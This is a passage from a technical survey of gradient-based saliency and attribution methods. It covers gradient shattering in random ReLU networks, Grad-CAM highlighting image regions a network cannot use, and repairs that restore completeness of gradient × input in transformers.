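The proof doesn't apply after training because training adjusts v and w together, so they are no longer independent. Suppose v has a correlation of 0.1 with the filters' weights on one pixel of the patch. With 256 filters, that pixel's average score is about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise. The average grows in proportion to the number of filters, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a wider layer makes the pixel stand out more. Nie and colleagues expect trained gradients to highlight pixels relevant to the class for this kind of reason, but they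 don't prove it.

### Counting the paths that two inputs share

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to know why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections. They study the derivative ∇ of the summed outputs with respect to one neuron, L layers below the output. For inputs i and j, they calculate the correlation

R = E[∇_i ∇_j] / √(E[∇_i²] · E[∇_j²]),

where the averages run over random draws of the weights.

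In the proof, the gradient is a sum over paths. Each path passes through one neuron in each layer and contributes the product of the weights along it if all its neurons are on. Products for different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are on for both inputs contribute to the covariance between the two gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the N neurons in each layer are on for each input and that a quarter are on for both. Each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, and the two inputs share (N/4)^L of them. The correlation in a plain network is therefore 1/2^L.

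With a skip connection around every layer, a path can pass through the layer or bypass it. Each layer then contributes 1 + 1 to the variance of the gradient but 1 + ½ to the covariance, because only the route through the layer loses half its paths. The correlation becomes (3/4)^L. (Skip connections slow the convergence of the z⁺ rule for a similar reason.)

Batch normalization changes how much each route counts. The variance of the signal on the skip path grows by one with every block, so batch normalization divides the input to block l by about √l. The route through that block then adds only 1/l as much variance as the route around it, and the correlation is

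R = (1/L) · (1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/4)(1 + 1/6) ⋯ (1 + 1/(2(L − 1))),

which falls in proportion to 1/√L in deep networks. Some designs also multiply each block's output by a small number β, usually between 0.1 and 0.3. For this case Balduzzi and colleagues give the approximation 1/(β√L), but at β = 0.1 and L = 10 it comes to 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The last two rows of the table therefore use the exact products.

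| Random network | Decay with depth | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | 0.056 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Skip connections and batch normalization | About 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| The same with β = 0.1 | About 1/(β√L) for large L | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The differences come from the length of the paths that carry the gradient, since each layer on a path halves the chance that the path is active for both inputs. At L = 50, every path in the plain network passes through all 50 layers. Weighted by the variance they contribute, paths pass through an average of 25 layers with skip connections alone and about 3.5 with batch normalization added. With β = 0.1 the average is 0.4, and two thirds of the variance comes from the single path that bypasses every block.

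That route contains no ReLU, so its contribution is the same for every input. Much of the similarity in the last row therefore comes from blocks that contribute very little. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in highway networks, a related design. A suitable weighting keeps the correlation near 0.61 at any depth, but it makes each layer's contribution increasingly trivial.

### Nearby inputs and real blocks

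The assumption that two inputs share a quarter of the neurons holds for typical pairs of inputs but not for nearby ones. Two patches separated by an angle θ both activate a random filter with probability (180° − θ)/360°, which is a quarter only if they are perpendicular. At an angle of 5 degrees, they share about 97 percent of their active filters. In the three-layer network of Nie and colleagues, the gradients for these patches have a correlation of 0.97, so a map can look like pure noise and still change little between similar inputs.

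This stability decreases with depth. If two inputs shared 97 percent of their active neurons in every layer, the correlation between their gradients in a plain network would be 0.74 after ten layers and 0.22 after 50. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that wide random ReLU networks of constant depth compute functions that are close to linear around an input, even though a ReLU's gradient can jump.

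Balduzzi and colleagues rely mainly on simulations to study how gradients at nearby inputs are related. They built random networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, a result they also prove for wide layers. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which even neighbouring points are unrelated. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections, batch normalization and β = 0.1 still had visible structure.

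The exponential rate for plain networks also depends on batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that two inputs both activate a quarter of the neurons on average in networks with batch normalization, but that this share rises with depth in networks without it. For two perpendicular inputs and very wide layers without biases or normalization, 50, 60, 66 and 71 percent of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other in the first four layers. After ten layers the correlation between the gradients is about 0.03, rather than the 0.001 that the exponential rate predicts. The rate therefore doesn't describe the usual VGG-16, which has no batch normalization.

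The formulas for skip connections don't fit ResNet-50 exactly either. Balduzzi and colleagues simplify each block to a single ReLU layer and say that this makes no essential difference. The decay is still far slower than exponential with two ReLU layers per block, but the same calculation then gives 0.06 instead of 0.16 at L = 50. ResNet-50 also has a ReLU after the addition in each of its 16 blocks, so every route through the network passes through ReLUs.

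They also tested untrained convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on random batches of CIFAR-10 images. As depth increased, the gradients for different images became unrelated much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them. They avoided this problem by initializing ReLU networks to be linear, and could then train networks of almost 200 layers without skip connections. This supports their explanation of why deep networks are hard to train. They expect the gradients to become less noisy during training, but their theorems apply only at initialization.

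### Unstable or uninformative?

A gradient map is unstable if it changes greatly between two nearly identical images. It is uninformative if it reveals nothing about how the network reached its output. Balduzzi and colleagues support the claim that gradient maps are unstable in deep random networks, with a proof for typical pairs of inputs and simulations for nearby pairs. Nie and colleagues do not support that claim or the claim that the maps are uninformative.

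The theorem shows that someone who sees only the map, without knowing the weights, can learn almost nothing from it about the image or the class. The map is still correct for any particular network. The three-layer network has no biases, so the noisy map multiplied pixel by pixel by the image sums exactly to the logit. A random network responds to arbitrary combinations of pixels, so an accurate account of its output should look arbitrary.

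Even in a plain random network with 50 layers, each gradient is the exact derivative at its own input. But if the gradient changes completely after an imperceptible step, a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if someone removed the snow behind a husky. Sarpong and Commey point out that even a stable gradient can be near zero for a feature that strongly affects the prediction, if the function is locally flat.

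A stable gradient map can still be uninformative. The checkerboard that Herdt and colleagues derive for a strided convolution is the same for every image, so it is perfectly stable but contains no information about any particular image.

### Graininess in trained networks

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how grainy gradient maps are in trained networks. Their measure, expected frequency, is higher when more of the map's variation occurs between neighbouring pixels. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on a small subset of ImageNet and stopped training each one at the same validation accuracy. The expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a smoothed version of ReLU (both in units of 10⁻⁴).

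In further tests, depth made little difference to the graininess, skip connections changed it slightly, and batch normalization generally increased it a lot. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that this still has to be reconciled with the finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise. The two results are compatible because expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one map, while the correlation R compares the gradients at two inputs. The networks also differ, since only one group trained theirs.

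Mehrpanah and colleagues also question whether the grain is noise. They argue that in images, where neighbouring pixels are similar, it reflects sharp changes in the function the network computes. Differentiation exaggerates such changes. For example, 0.01 · sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative, cos(100x), reaches 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that, in general, the gradient amplifies high frequencies and averaging over altered inputs dampens them.

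SmoothGrad uses such averaging to clean up gradient maps, taking the mean gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added to each. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that tiny perturbations can change the gradients of ReLU networks erratically. But the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, as Sarpong and Commey note, so the cleaner map describes that model rather than the original classifier. If the classifier depends on fine detail, SmoothGrad hides that dependence.

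Gradient maps depend on the training objective as well as the architecture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave a noisy gradient map, while adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, gave maps with only a few large scores. The paper explains this with a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, in which adversarial training acts like a penalty that favours sparse maps. This again extends a result from an idealized network to a real one, although here the ResNet-50 maps agree with the theorem.

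### Vision transformers

On pretrained ImageNet classifiers, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an expected frequency of 0.263 for ResNet-50 and 0.222 for the vision transformer ViT-B16, averaged over 1,000 images, so the transformer's maps were less grainy. Its GELU activation doesn't seem to explain the difference. When they trained the same transformer from scratch on the small subset of ImageNet, the GELU version's maps were slightly grainier than the ReLU version's (0.248 versus 0.239), the opposite of what their theory predicts.

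SmoothGrad lowered the value for ResNet-50 to 0.247 but hardly changed it for the transformer (0.221). The transformer's gradients may already be stable, or they may have nothing stable in them, since averaging many unrelated noise maps gives a fainter noise map with the same frequencies. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the gradients at nearby images directly.

*DAVE* gives a reason to expect some instability. It writes each transformer layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to the input, plus a bias. The derivative has two parts, the matrix and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. For example, if f(x) = a(x) · x with a(x) = 1 + 0.01 · sin(100x), then near x = 3 the weight a(x) stays within one percent of 1, but the derivative swings between about −2 and 4. In a ReLU network the second term is zero inside each linear region, but attention and layer normalization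 make it nonzero almost everywhere. *DAVE* illustrates the effect with a toy example and removes the term from its heat maps, so they no longer show the network's sensitivity to small changes.

No one seems to have published a test of either random-network theorem on trained transformers, but papers on transformers still use the theorems' terms. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for models that process images and text, says "gradient shattering" causes speckled heat maps and describes shattering as fluctuation across layers. Balduzzi and colleagues define shattering as a loss of similarity between gradients at different inputs, and their proof covers only random ReLU networks.

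Part of the argument might carry over to random transformers. If layer normalization comes at the start of each block, it shrinks the growing signal on the skip path much as batch normalization does, so short paths should again dominate. But layer normalization doesn't subtract the average over the dataset, so we have no reason to expect two images to share only a quarter of the active neurons. The attention weights also depend on the input, so a path's contribution changes between images even if every neuron on it stays active.

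## Grad-CAM and image regions the network cannot use

Gradient maps are grainy partly because backpropagation runs through every layer down to the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that stops at the last convolutional layer, where each channel still forms a small picture. Its maps are smooth and differ clearly between classes, but they can also highlight parts of an image that have no influence on the output. Whether they do depends mainly on how the layers after the last convolution use the channels.

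### One weight for a whole channel

Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit f over each channel,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij,

and uses the averages to weight the channels:

score at (i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij).

The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU because positions with negative sums probably belong to other classes and because the maps located objects less well without it.

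Suppose there is one channel with two positions, with activations of 1 at the top and 2 at the bottom. The classifier multiplies the top by 4 and the bottom by 0, so the output is 4 and doesn't depend on the bottom. The gradient is 4 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which averages to 2. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by this average, so the unused bottom position scores 2 · 2 = 4, higher than the top's 2 · 1 = 2.

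Multiplying gradient and activation position by position gives 4 and 0, which is correct. This is gradient × input applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed it as HiResCAM. If a single dense layer follows the last convolution, the HiResCAM scores before the final ReLU are exactly the terms that this layer adds up, so they sum to the logit minus its bias.

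Completeness alone doesn't prevent the error. XGradCAM, another variant, averages the gradients across positions, weighting each by the activation there. In the example, the channel's weight becomes (4 · 1 + 0 · 2)/3 = 4/3, and the scores are 4/3 and 8/3. They sum to the output of 4, as completeness requires, but two thirds still goes to the unused position.

### The proof for a half-blind network

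The example shows that the error is possible, but not that it is common. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) proves that it is to be expected in a random network. The paper's idealized network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling, and then dense layers without biases. The paper first derives a closed-form expression for α_k. To get α_k, the weights along each path of active neurons from the pooled channel to the logit are multiplied together, and the sum of these products is divided by the number of positions before pooling. With a single dense layer, α_k is the sum of that channel's weights divided by the number of positions.

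For the theorem, they use a single dense layer and set all its weights for the lower half of the pooled map to zero. The network then can't use the lower half of the image, except for a few pixels at the boundary that filters in the upper half also cover. They draw the filters and the remaining weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the map measures h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and m is the image patch at position (i, j), then for V > 20

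E[score at (i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖.

The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the lower half.

The proof fixes the filters first, which also fixes the activations. Each α_k is a sum of Gaussian weights with mean zero, so the weighted sum of the activations at a position is also Gaussian with mean zero. That sum is positive half the time, and the final ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the expected score is positive. The size of the expected score depends on how strongly the filters respond to the patch, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues bound that response using Chebyshev's inequality. The proof requires more than 20 filters only because of that inequality, since the expected score is positive for smaller networks too.

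A positive average is a weak result by itself, since any random quantity with mean zero has a positive average after a ReLU. More importantly, the formula is the same for positions in the upper and lower halves, so on average over random weights, Grad-CAM scores a patch by its brightness whether or not the network can use that patch.

The proof assumes random weights in both the dense layer and the filters. It also assumes a single convolutional layer, so that the score can be expressed in terms of the image patch, because a random filter's response to a fixed patch is Gaussian with standard deviation τ‖m‖. Much weaker assumptions are enough to show that the average score is positive. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last dense layer reverses every α_k but leaves the activations unchanged. If both versions of the network are equally likely, the score is positive for one of them unless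 the sum is zero. This argument works with any number of convolutional and dense layers, even trained ones, as long as the last layer is random.

Training the last layer breaks the symmetry. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that networks stay close to their initial weights in certain regimes, but they don't rely on that result for realistic classifiers and test a trained one instead.

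### A trained network that cannot see the bottom of the image

They modified VGG-16 by removing the last max-pooling layer, leaving a final map of 14 × 14 positions. In the first dense layer, they fixed the weights for the map's bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. The upper five rows still receive information from well below their own position, because each convolution also takes input from neighbouring positions, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent, have no influence on the output. Trained on ImageNet, the network reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

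Because the network can't use this strip, any score there is known to be wrong, which is rare in tests of heat maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the part the network can use and another of the same species in the strip. They made STACK-MIX by joining pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and STACK-GEN by using the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on top of another.

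They divided the size of the map within the strip by the size of the whole map, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The table gives the average ratio times 100. The last row, calculated for this report, is for a map with the same score everywhere.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
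| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

All the methods except HiResCAM use one weight per channel and differ in how they choose it. AblationCAM, for example, sets a channel to zero and records how far the logit falls, while Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximize the class score. Better weights can't solve the problem, because a channel that is useful at the top of the image has the same weight at the bottom.

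A ratio of 0.227 means that about 5 percent of the squared scores are in the strip, not that 22.7 percent of the map is. A uniform map would have 24 percent of its squared scores there, so Grad-CAM does favour the visible part. The choice of images probably also raises the ratio, since a second animal of the same species activates the same channels as the first. A strip of plain grass might receive much lower scores.

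HiResCAM's zero follows from the design, because the gradient is exactly zero at all masked positions. But its map is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only the bottom 24 percent can't affect the output. The band in between influences the output because the unmasked positions above it also depend on some of its pixels. HiResCAM correctly identifies the positions that the dense layer uses, but enlarging the map treats each position as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it.

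Grad-CAM passed the randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but a map can change with the weights and still highlight regions the network doesn't use.

### Why global average pooling matters

Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a single linear layer after the convolutions has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet-50 doesn't meet the other premise of their theorem, because global average pooling comes before the linear layer. Its logit is

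f = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij + b,

so the gradient is w_k/Z at every position of channel k. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin prove this for every network with such a head, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. Both maps also equal the one from CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalizes, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the software rescales the map.

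In the example with two positions, global average pooling would force the two weights to be equal. If both were 2, the output would be 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 6, and Grad-CAM's scores of 2 and 4 would be correct. This head also rules out the masked network, because setting a channel's weight to zero for the bottom would also set it to zero for the top.

This identity holds for trained weights, and the biases and skip connections in the layers below don't affect it. The failure can occur in VGG-16, because the first of its three dense layers has separate weights for each position. Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM highlights only relevant positions covers a single dense layer, so it doesn't apply to networks like VGG-16.

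Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare the two methods. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the HiResCAM maps always matched the true contributions of the positions, as they must by definition in a network with a single dense layer. The Grad-CAM maps never matched them. Only this second result is informative, and it doesn't apply to the standard versions of these networks, which include the pooling.

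They also showed pairs of maps from the modified ResNet-34 to online workers. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger in 71 percent of their answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14 percent. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8 versus 29.1 percent on average). A map that spreads over the whole dog looks more convincing than one that marks only the part the network used, which may be why users seldom notice the error.

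The guarantee for ResNet-50 applies only to the layer immediately before pooling. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) stresses that this layer is not the last convolutional layer, because normalization and a ReLU come in between. Suppose the last convolution outputs 2 at some position, batch normalization subtracts 3, and the skip connection adds nothing. The ReLU then outputs 0, so the position contributes nothing to the logit. Grad-CAM applied to the convolution still multiplies the 2 by the channel's average gradient.

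Cai measured the effect of this choice on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. He dimmed the pixels that each map highlighted and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability, as a percentage of its original value. A larger drop suggests that the map highlighted pixels the network relied on.

| Layer used in ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | XGradCAM | Random channel weights |
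|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before pooling | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 14.4 |
| Last convolution | 38.4 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 14.3 |

The first three methods give identical results just before the pooling, as the theory requires, but differ one step earlier. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM remain close at that step, so the error from averaging seems small there. We can't tell from the score which of the two is more accurate, because a map that covers more of the image removes more pixels and tends to cause a larger drop.

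### Transformer tokens

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, but one can treat each entry of its token vectors as a channel with one value per image patch. Many vision transformers read the class from a special class token and ignore the final vectors of the patches. In these models, the gradient for each patch is zero at the output of the last block. Averaging over the patches gives every channel a weight of zero, so the map is blank. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly blank maps of this kind in ViT-B/16.

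Some implementations avoid the blank map by taking the channel weights from the class token's gradient and applying them to the patches. Suppose a channel has the value 3 in the class token and 1 and 2 in two patches, and the classifier multiplies the class token's value by 4. The patches then score 4 and 8, although changing either patch's value at this layer would leave the output at 12. The masked network's map has the same error, but here the classifier uses none of the highlighted positions. The map may still look sensible, because the patches can hold information that the class token collected from them in earlier layers.

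Before the attention step of the last block, the patches do affect the class token, but to different degrees. If the class token gives 90 percent of its attention to the first patch and 10 percent to the second, the gradients with the attention weights held fixed are 3.6 and 0.4. Their average is 2, so Grad-CAM scores the patches 2 and 4, while their actual contributions are 3.6 and 0.8. Attention therefore brings back the problem that global average pooling removes from ResNet-50.

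Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for a single image and class on ViT-B/16, depending on the block, the position within the block and the source of the gradients. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others looked almost like negatives of those maps. They also examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 26 (about 15 percent) justified a version for transformers or cited one that they used, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The papers came from a few major venues, but the results suggest that readers often can't tell which map they are looking at.

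The Swin Transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image, averages all its final tokens instead of using a class token. The argument for ResNet-50 therefore applies unchanged to the layer before the averaging, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. In Cai's test on the smallest Swin model, dimming the pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted at this layer lowered the class probability by 39.1 percent, compared with 15.3 percent when the channel weights were random.

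Cai then tested the methods at the normalization layer at the start of the last block, so that the gradients passed through attention. Most of them, including Grad-CAM, no longer beat random channel weights on his main scores. Averaging over positions can't be the only cause, because HiResCAM doesn't average and failed too. Cai suggests that self-attention may be too complex for the simple approximations behind these methods. Two variants that discard negative products before summing the channels did beat the random weights. But he doubts that they explain the prediction, since they tend to highlight the foreground regardless of the class.

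## Completeness of gradient × input in transformers

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores sum to the output. In a transformer they usually don't, even if no layer has a bias, and at certain points in the network they sum to zero whatever the output is. Layer normalization causes the zero sums, and self-attention adds a separate error. Researchers have corrected both by changing the backward pass, and the resulting heat maps usually do better in tests. It is less clear whether the correct sums cause the improvement.

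### Euler's theorem and layer normalization

Suppose that multiplying a function's input by any positive k multiplies its output by k^p. Euler's theorem then gives the sum of the gradient × input scores:

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = p · f(x).

Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k^p f(x) with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives x · ∇f(x) = p f(x), so the gradient × input scores sum to p times the output. A ReLU network without biases has p = 1, so its scores sum to the output. Layer normalization has p = 0 because rescaling a vector before normalization leaves the result unchanged, so the scores across the layer sum to zero.

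The simplest example uses root-mean-square normalization, a variant in Meta's Llama language models that doesn't subtract the mean:

y_i = x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_N²)/N + ε).

For x = (3, 4) and a negligible ε, the denominator is √12.5, or 3.536, and the first output is 3/3.536 = 0.849. The derivatives of this output are 0.1810 with respect to x₁ and −0.1358 with respect to x₂, so the scores are +0.543 and −0.543. The second score is negative because raising x₂ increases the denominator, which lowers the first output.

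The constant ε keeps the sum from being exactly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fraction ε/(v + ε) of the total score remains after layer normalization, where v is the variance. With root-mean-square normalization, the mean square replaces v. For ε = 0.00001 and the example's mean square of 12.5, less than a millionth remains. The paper describes the averages as running over tokens, whereas transformers normally average over the entries of one token's vector, but the derivation is the same in both cases.

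If the backward pass treats the denominator as a constant, the scores are 0.849 and 0, which sum to the output. Layer normalization then behaves like frozen batch normalization, whose denominator is constant.

In theory, integrated gradients also solves the problem because it is complete for any smooth function, but in practice it has to approximate an integral. Between a zero baseline and (3, 4), nearly all the change in the first output happens very close to zero, where ε still matters. With ε = 0.00001 and 50 evenly spaced steps, evaluating the gradient at the far end of each step gives a total of about 0.002, while the correct total is 0.849. If the gradient is evaluated at the near end, the first step alone contributes about 19. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove that this instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps.

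### Where the sum is exactly zero

Gradient × input scores sum to zero, apart from the effect of ε, for any vector that affects the logit only through a normalization. Most recent language models normalize at the start of each block and again just before computing the logits. The scores at the input to that final normalization therefore sum to zero for every logit.

BERT, an older language model, normalizes after each block instead. It also sums a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector for each token and normalizes the result before the first block. Rescaling one token's summed vector therefore does not change the network's output. As a result, gradient × input summed over the entries of that vector is zero for every token, and the heat map of token scores is blank.

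A developer can avoid the blank map by scoring only the word vectors. But a token's word, position and segment scores sum to zero, so the word score is the negative of the other two combined. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that the LRP rules for transformers ignore the position vectors, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance associated with a word's position.

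In a network that normalizes at the start of each block, the skip connection bypasses the normalization. Rescaling the block's input vector therefore changes what the skip connection carries but not what the block adds to it. This changes the proportions of the two, so the gradient × input attributions generally don't sum to zero.

Suppose the skip connection around a single block carries (3, 0) and the block adds (0, 4). The final normalization receives (3, 4), and the output is its first entry, 0.849. By Euler's theorem, the block's contribution adds nothing to the sum of the scores at the block's input, so the sum comes only from the skip connection and is 3 · 0.1810 = 0.543. If the skip connection carries (0, 4) and the block adds (3, 0), the output is still 0.849 but the sum is −0.543. The sum can therefore be too small or have the wrong sign.

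A language model predicts the next word from the last token's vector. In the last block, the other tokens' skip connections don't reach that vector, so those tokens can affect it only through attention, after a normalization. At the input of the last block, every token except the last therefore has a score of zero. In a transformer with only one block, these scores are the heat map over the words, so the last word gets all the relevance even if the network relied on an earlier one. For the same reason, in a vision transformer that reads the class from a class token, HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations at each position, would score every image patch zero at the input of the last block.

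The gradient itself is nonzero at these points. In the example, it is (0.1810, −0.1358), which is perpendicular to the input (3, 4). Gradient × input is zero because it measures the effect of scaling the whole vector. The length of the gradient, which many developers use to score a word, can still be informative.

### Self-attention

In self-attention, each token receives a weighted average of value vectors, Σ_i p_i v_i. Gradient × input would be complete if the weights p_i were constant, but the network computes them by applying softmax to match scores q_i. Each match score is the product of a query from the receiving token and a key from token i.

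Multiplying all the token vectors by k multiplies the values by k and, if there are no biases, the match scores by k². Self-attention therefore has no single power p. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives the sum of the scores directly:

Σ_i p_i v_i + 2 · Cov(q, v),

where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The first term is the output and the second is the error. The factor of 2 arises because each match score depends on the tokens twice, through the query and through the key.

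Ali and colleagues prove the same formula by assuming that the tokens and match scores have a mean of zero under the attention weights. They present this assumption as a simplification and give a longer equation for the general case. The two extra terms in the longer equation both equal the covariance, so the short formula holds even without the assumption.

For example, suppose a token attends to two others with match scores 0 and 1.099 and values 1 and 5. Softmax turns the match scores into weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the output is 4. The covariance is 0.824, and the gradient × input attributions sum to 5.648. If the match scores are swapped, the output is 2, the covariance is −0.824, and the attributions sum to 0.352. The attributions sum to more than the output when the token attends mainly to values that raise the output, and to less when it attends mainly to values that lower it.

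There are two common ways to repair this. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through softmax using gradient × input. The table shows all three methods applied to the first version of the example.

| Method | First value | Second value | Second key | Query | Sum |
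|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.250 | 3.750 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 5.648 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.250 | 3.750 | 0 | 0 | 4.000 |
| AttnLRP | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 2.412 |

The first key's attribution is zero throughout because its match score is zero. Only treating the attention weights as constant gives the correct sum of 4. But this gives the query no credit, even though a different query could have reversed the match scores and lowered the output to 2. A word that matters because it directs attention elsewhere can therefore disappear from the heat map. AttnLRP gives such a word some credit but doesn't conserve the total. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defends this lack of conservation by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias, since softmax's output isn't zero when all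 its inputs are.

### Feed-forward layers

GELU is the usual activation in the small dense networks between the attention layers. At z = 1 it outputs z · Φ(z) = 0.841, but gradient × input gives 1.083 because the gate Φ(z) also rises with z. For SiLU, a similar activation, Mehri and colleagues calculate an output of 0.731 and a score of 0.928 at the same point. The error disappears where the gate is nearly 0 or 1. Treating the gate as a constant, which is the same as using LRP's factor f(z)/z, makes the score equal to the output.

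SwiGLU, which Llama and some vision transformers use, multiplies the outputs of two branches. If gradient × input is complete for each branch, it counts their product twice. For example, if the branches output 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each branch receives a score of 6, for a total of 12. Mehri and colleagues halve the gradient to each branch, so each receives 3.

LibraGrad combines this rule with treating gates, attention weights and normalization denominators as constants. A transformer with all these changes provably satisfies Srinivas and Fleuret's identity for networks with biases, in which the input terms and the bias terms together sum to the output. The input scores alone still don't sum to the output unless the bias terms happen to cancel.

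These repairs block or rescale derivatives in the backward pass but leave the forward pass, and therefore the network's predictions, unchanged. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP can both be implemented as gradient × input with such modified derivatives. For AttnLRP, this implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and Llama. Like the heat maps from *DAVE*, the repaired maps no longer show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

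### Tests of the repaired heat maps

Completeness would be useful if it made heat maps more faithful, meaning that the highest scores went to the inputs the network relied on most. Ali and colleagues tested this on nine datasets. Seven contained text, such as film reviews and tweets. The other two represented molecules (BACE) and handwritten digits divided into small regions (MNIST) as graphs for Graphormer, a graph transformer.

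The insertion test starts with an empty input, adds the words or graph nodes with the highest scores first, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. The removal test removes the inputs with the smallest absolute scores first and measures the squared change in the logits, which should stay small. The table shows some of the results, including those for SST-2, a set of film reviews.

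| Method | SST-2, insertion (higher is better) | SST-2, removal (lower is better) | BACE, insertion | MNIST, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention repaired | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalization repaired | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both repaired | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

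Repairing both layers gave the best result on every dataset and in both tests. Most of the improvement came from repairing normalization, as one would expect if the cancelled scores were the main problem.

Mehri and colleagues found larger improvements in vision transformers. To compute a deletion score, they covered image patches in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the classifier failed. Averaged over seven models, the deletion score of gradient × input rose from 30.7 to 45.1 with their repairs, compared with 25.4 for random attribution scores. FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input and the bias terms from all layers, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. They describe the improvement as universal, but there were exceptions, such as MURA, a set of medical X-rays, where the repairs lowered the deletion score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6.

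They also left out individual repairs on EVA2-S, a small vision transformer with SwiGLU layers, to see which ones mattered.

| What FullGrad+ leaves out | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 |
| Repair of the activations | 71.6 |
| Bias terms | 71.5 |
| Repair of the SwiGLU products | 67.0 |
| Repair of attention | 65.2 |
| Repair of attention and normalization | 61.2 |
| Repair of normalization | 49.9 |
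| All repairs | 48.0 |

Leaving normalization unrepaired again lowers the score most, to 49.9. Leaving attention unrepaired as well raises it to 61.2, so the repairs interact, and repairing one layer without the other can lower the score. Omitting the bias terms breaks completeness but lowers the score by only 0.2 points.

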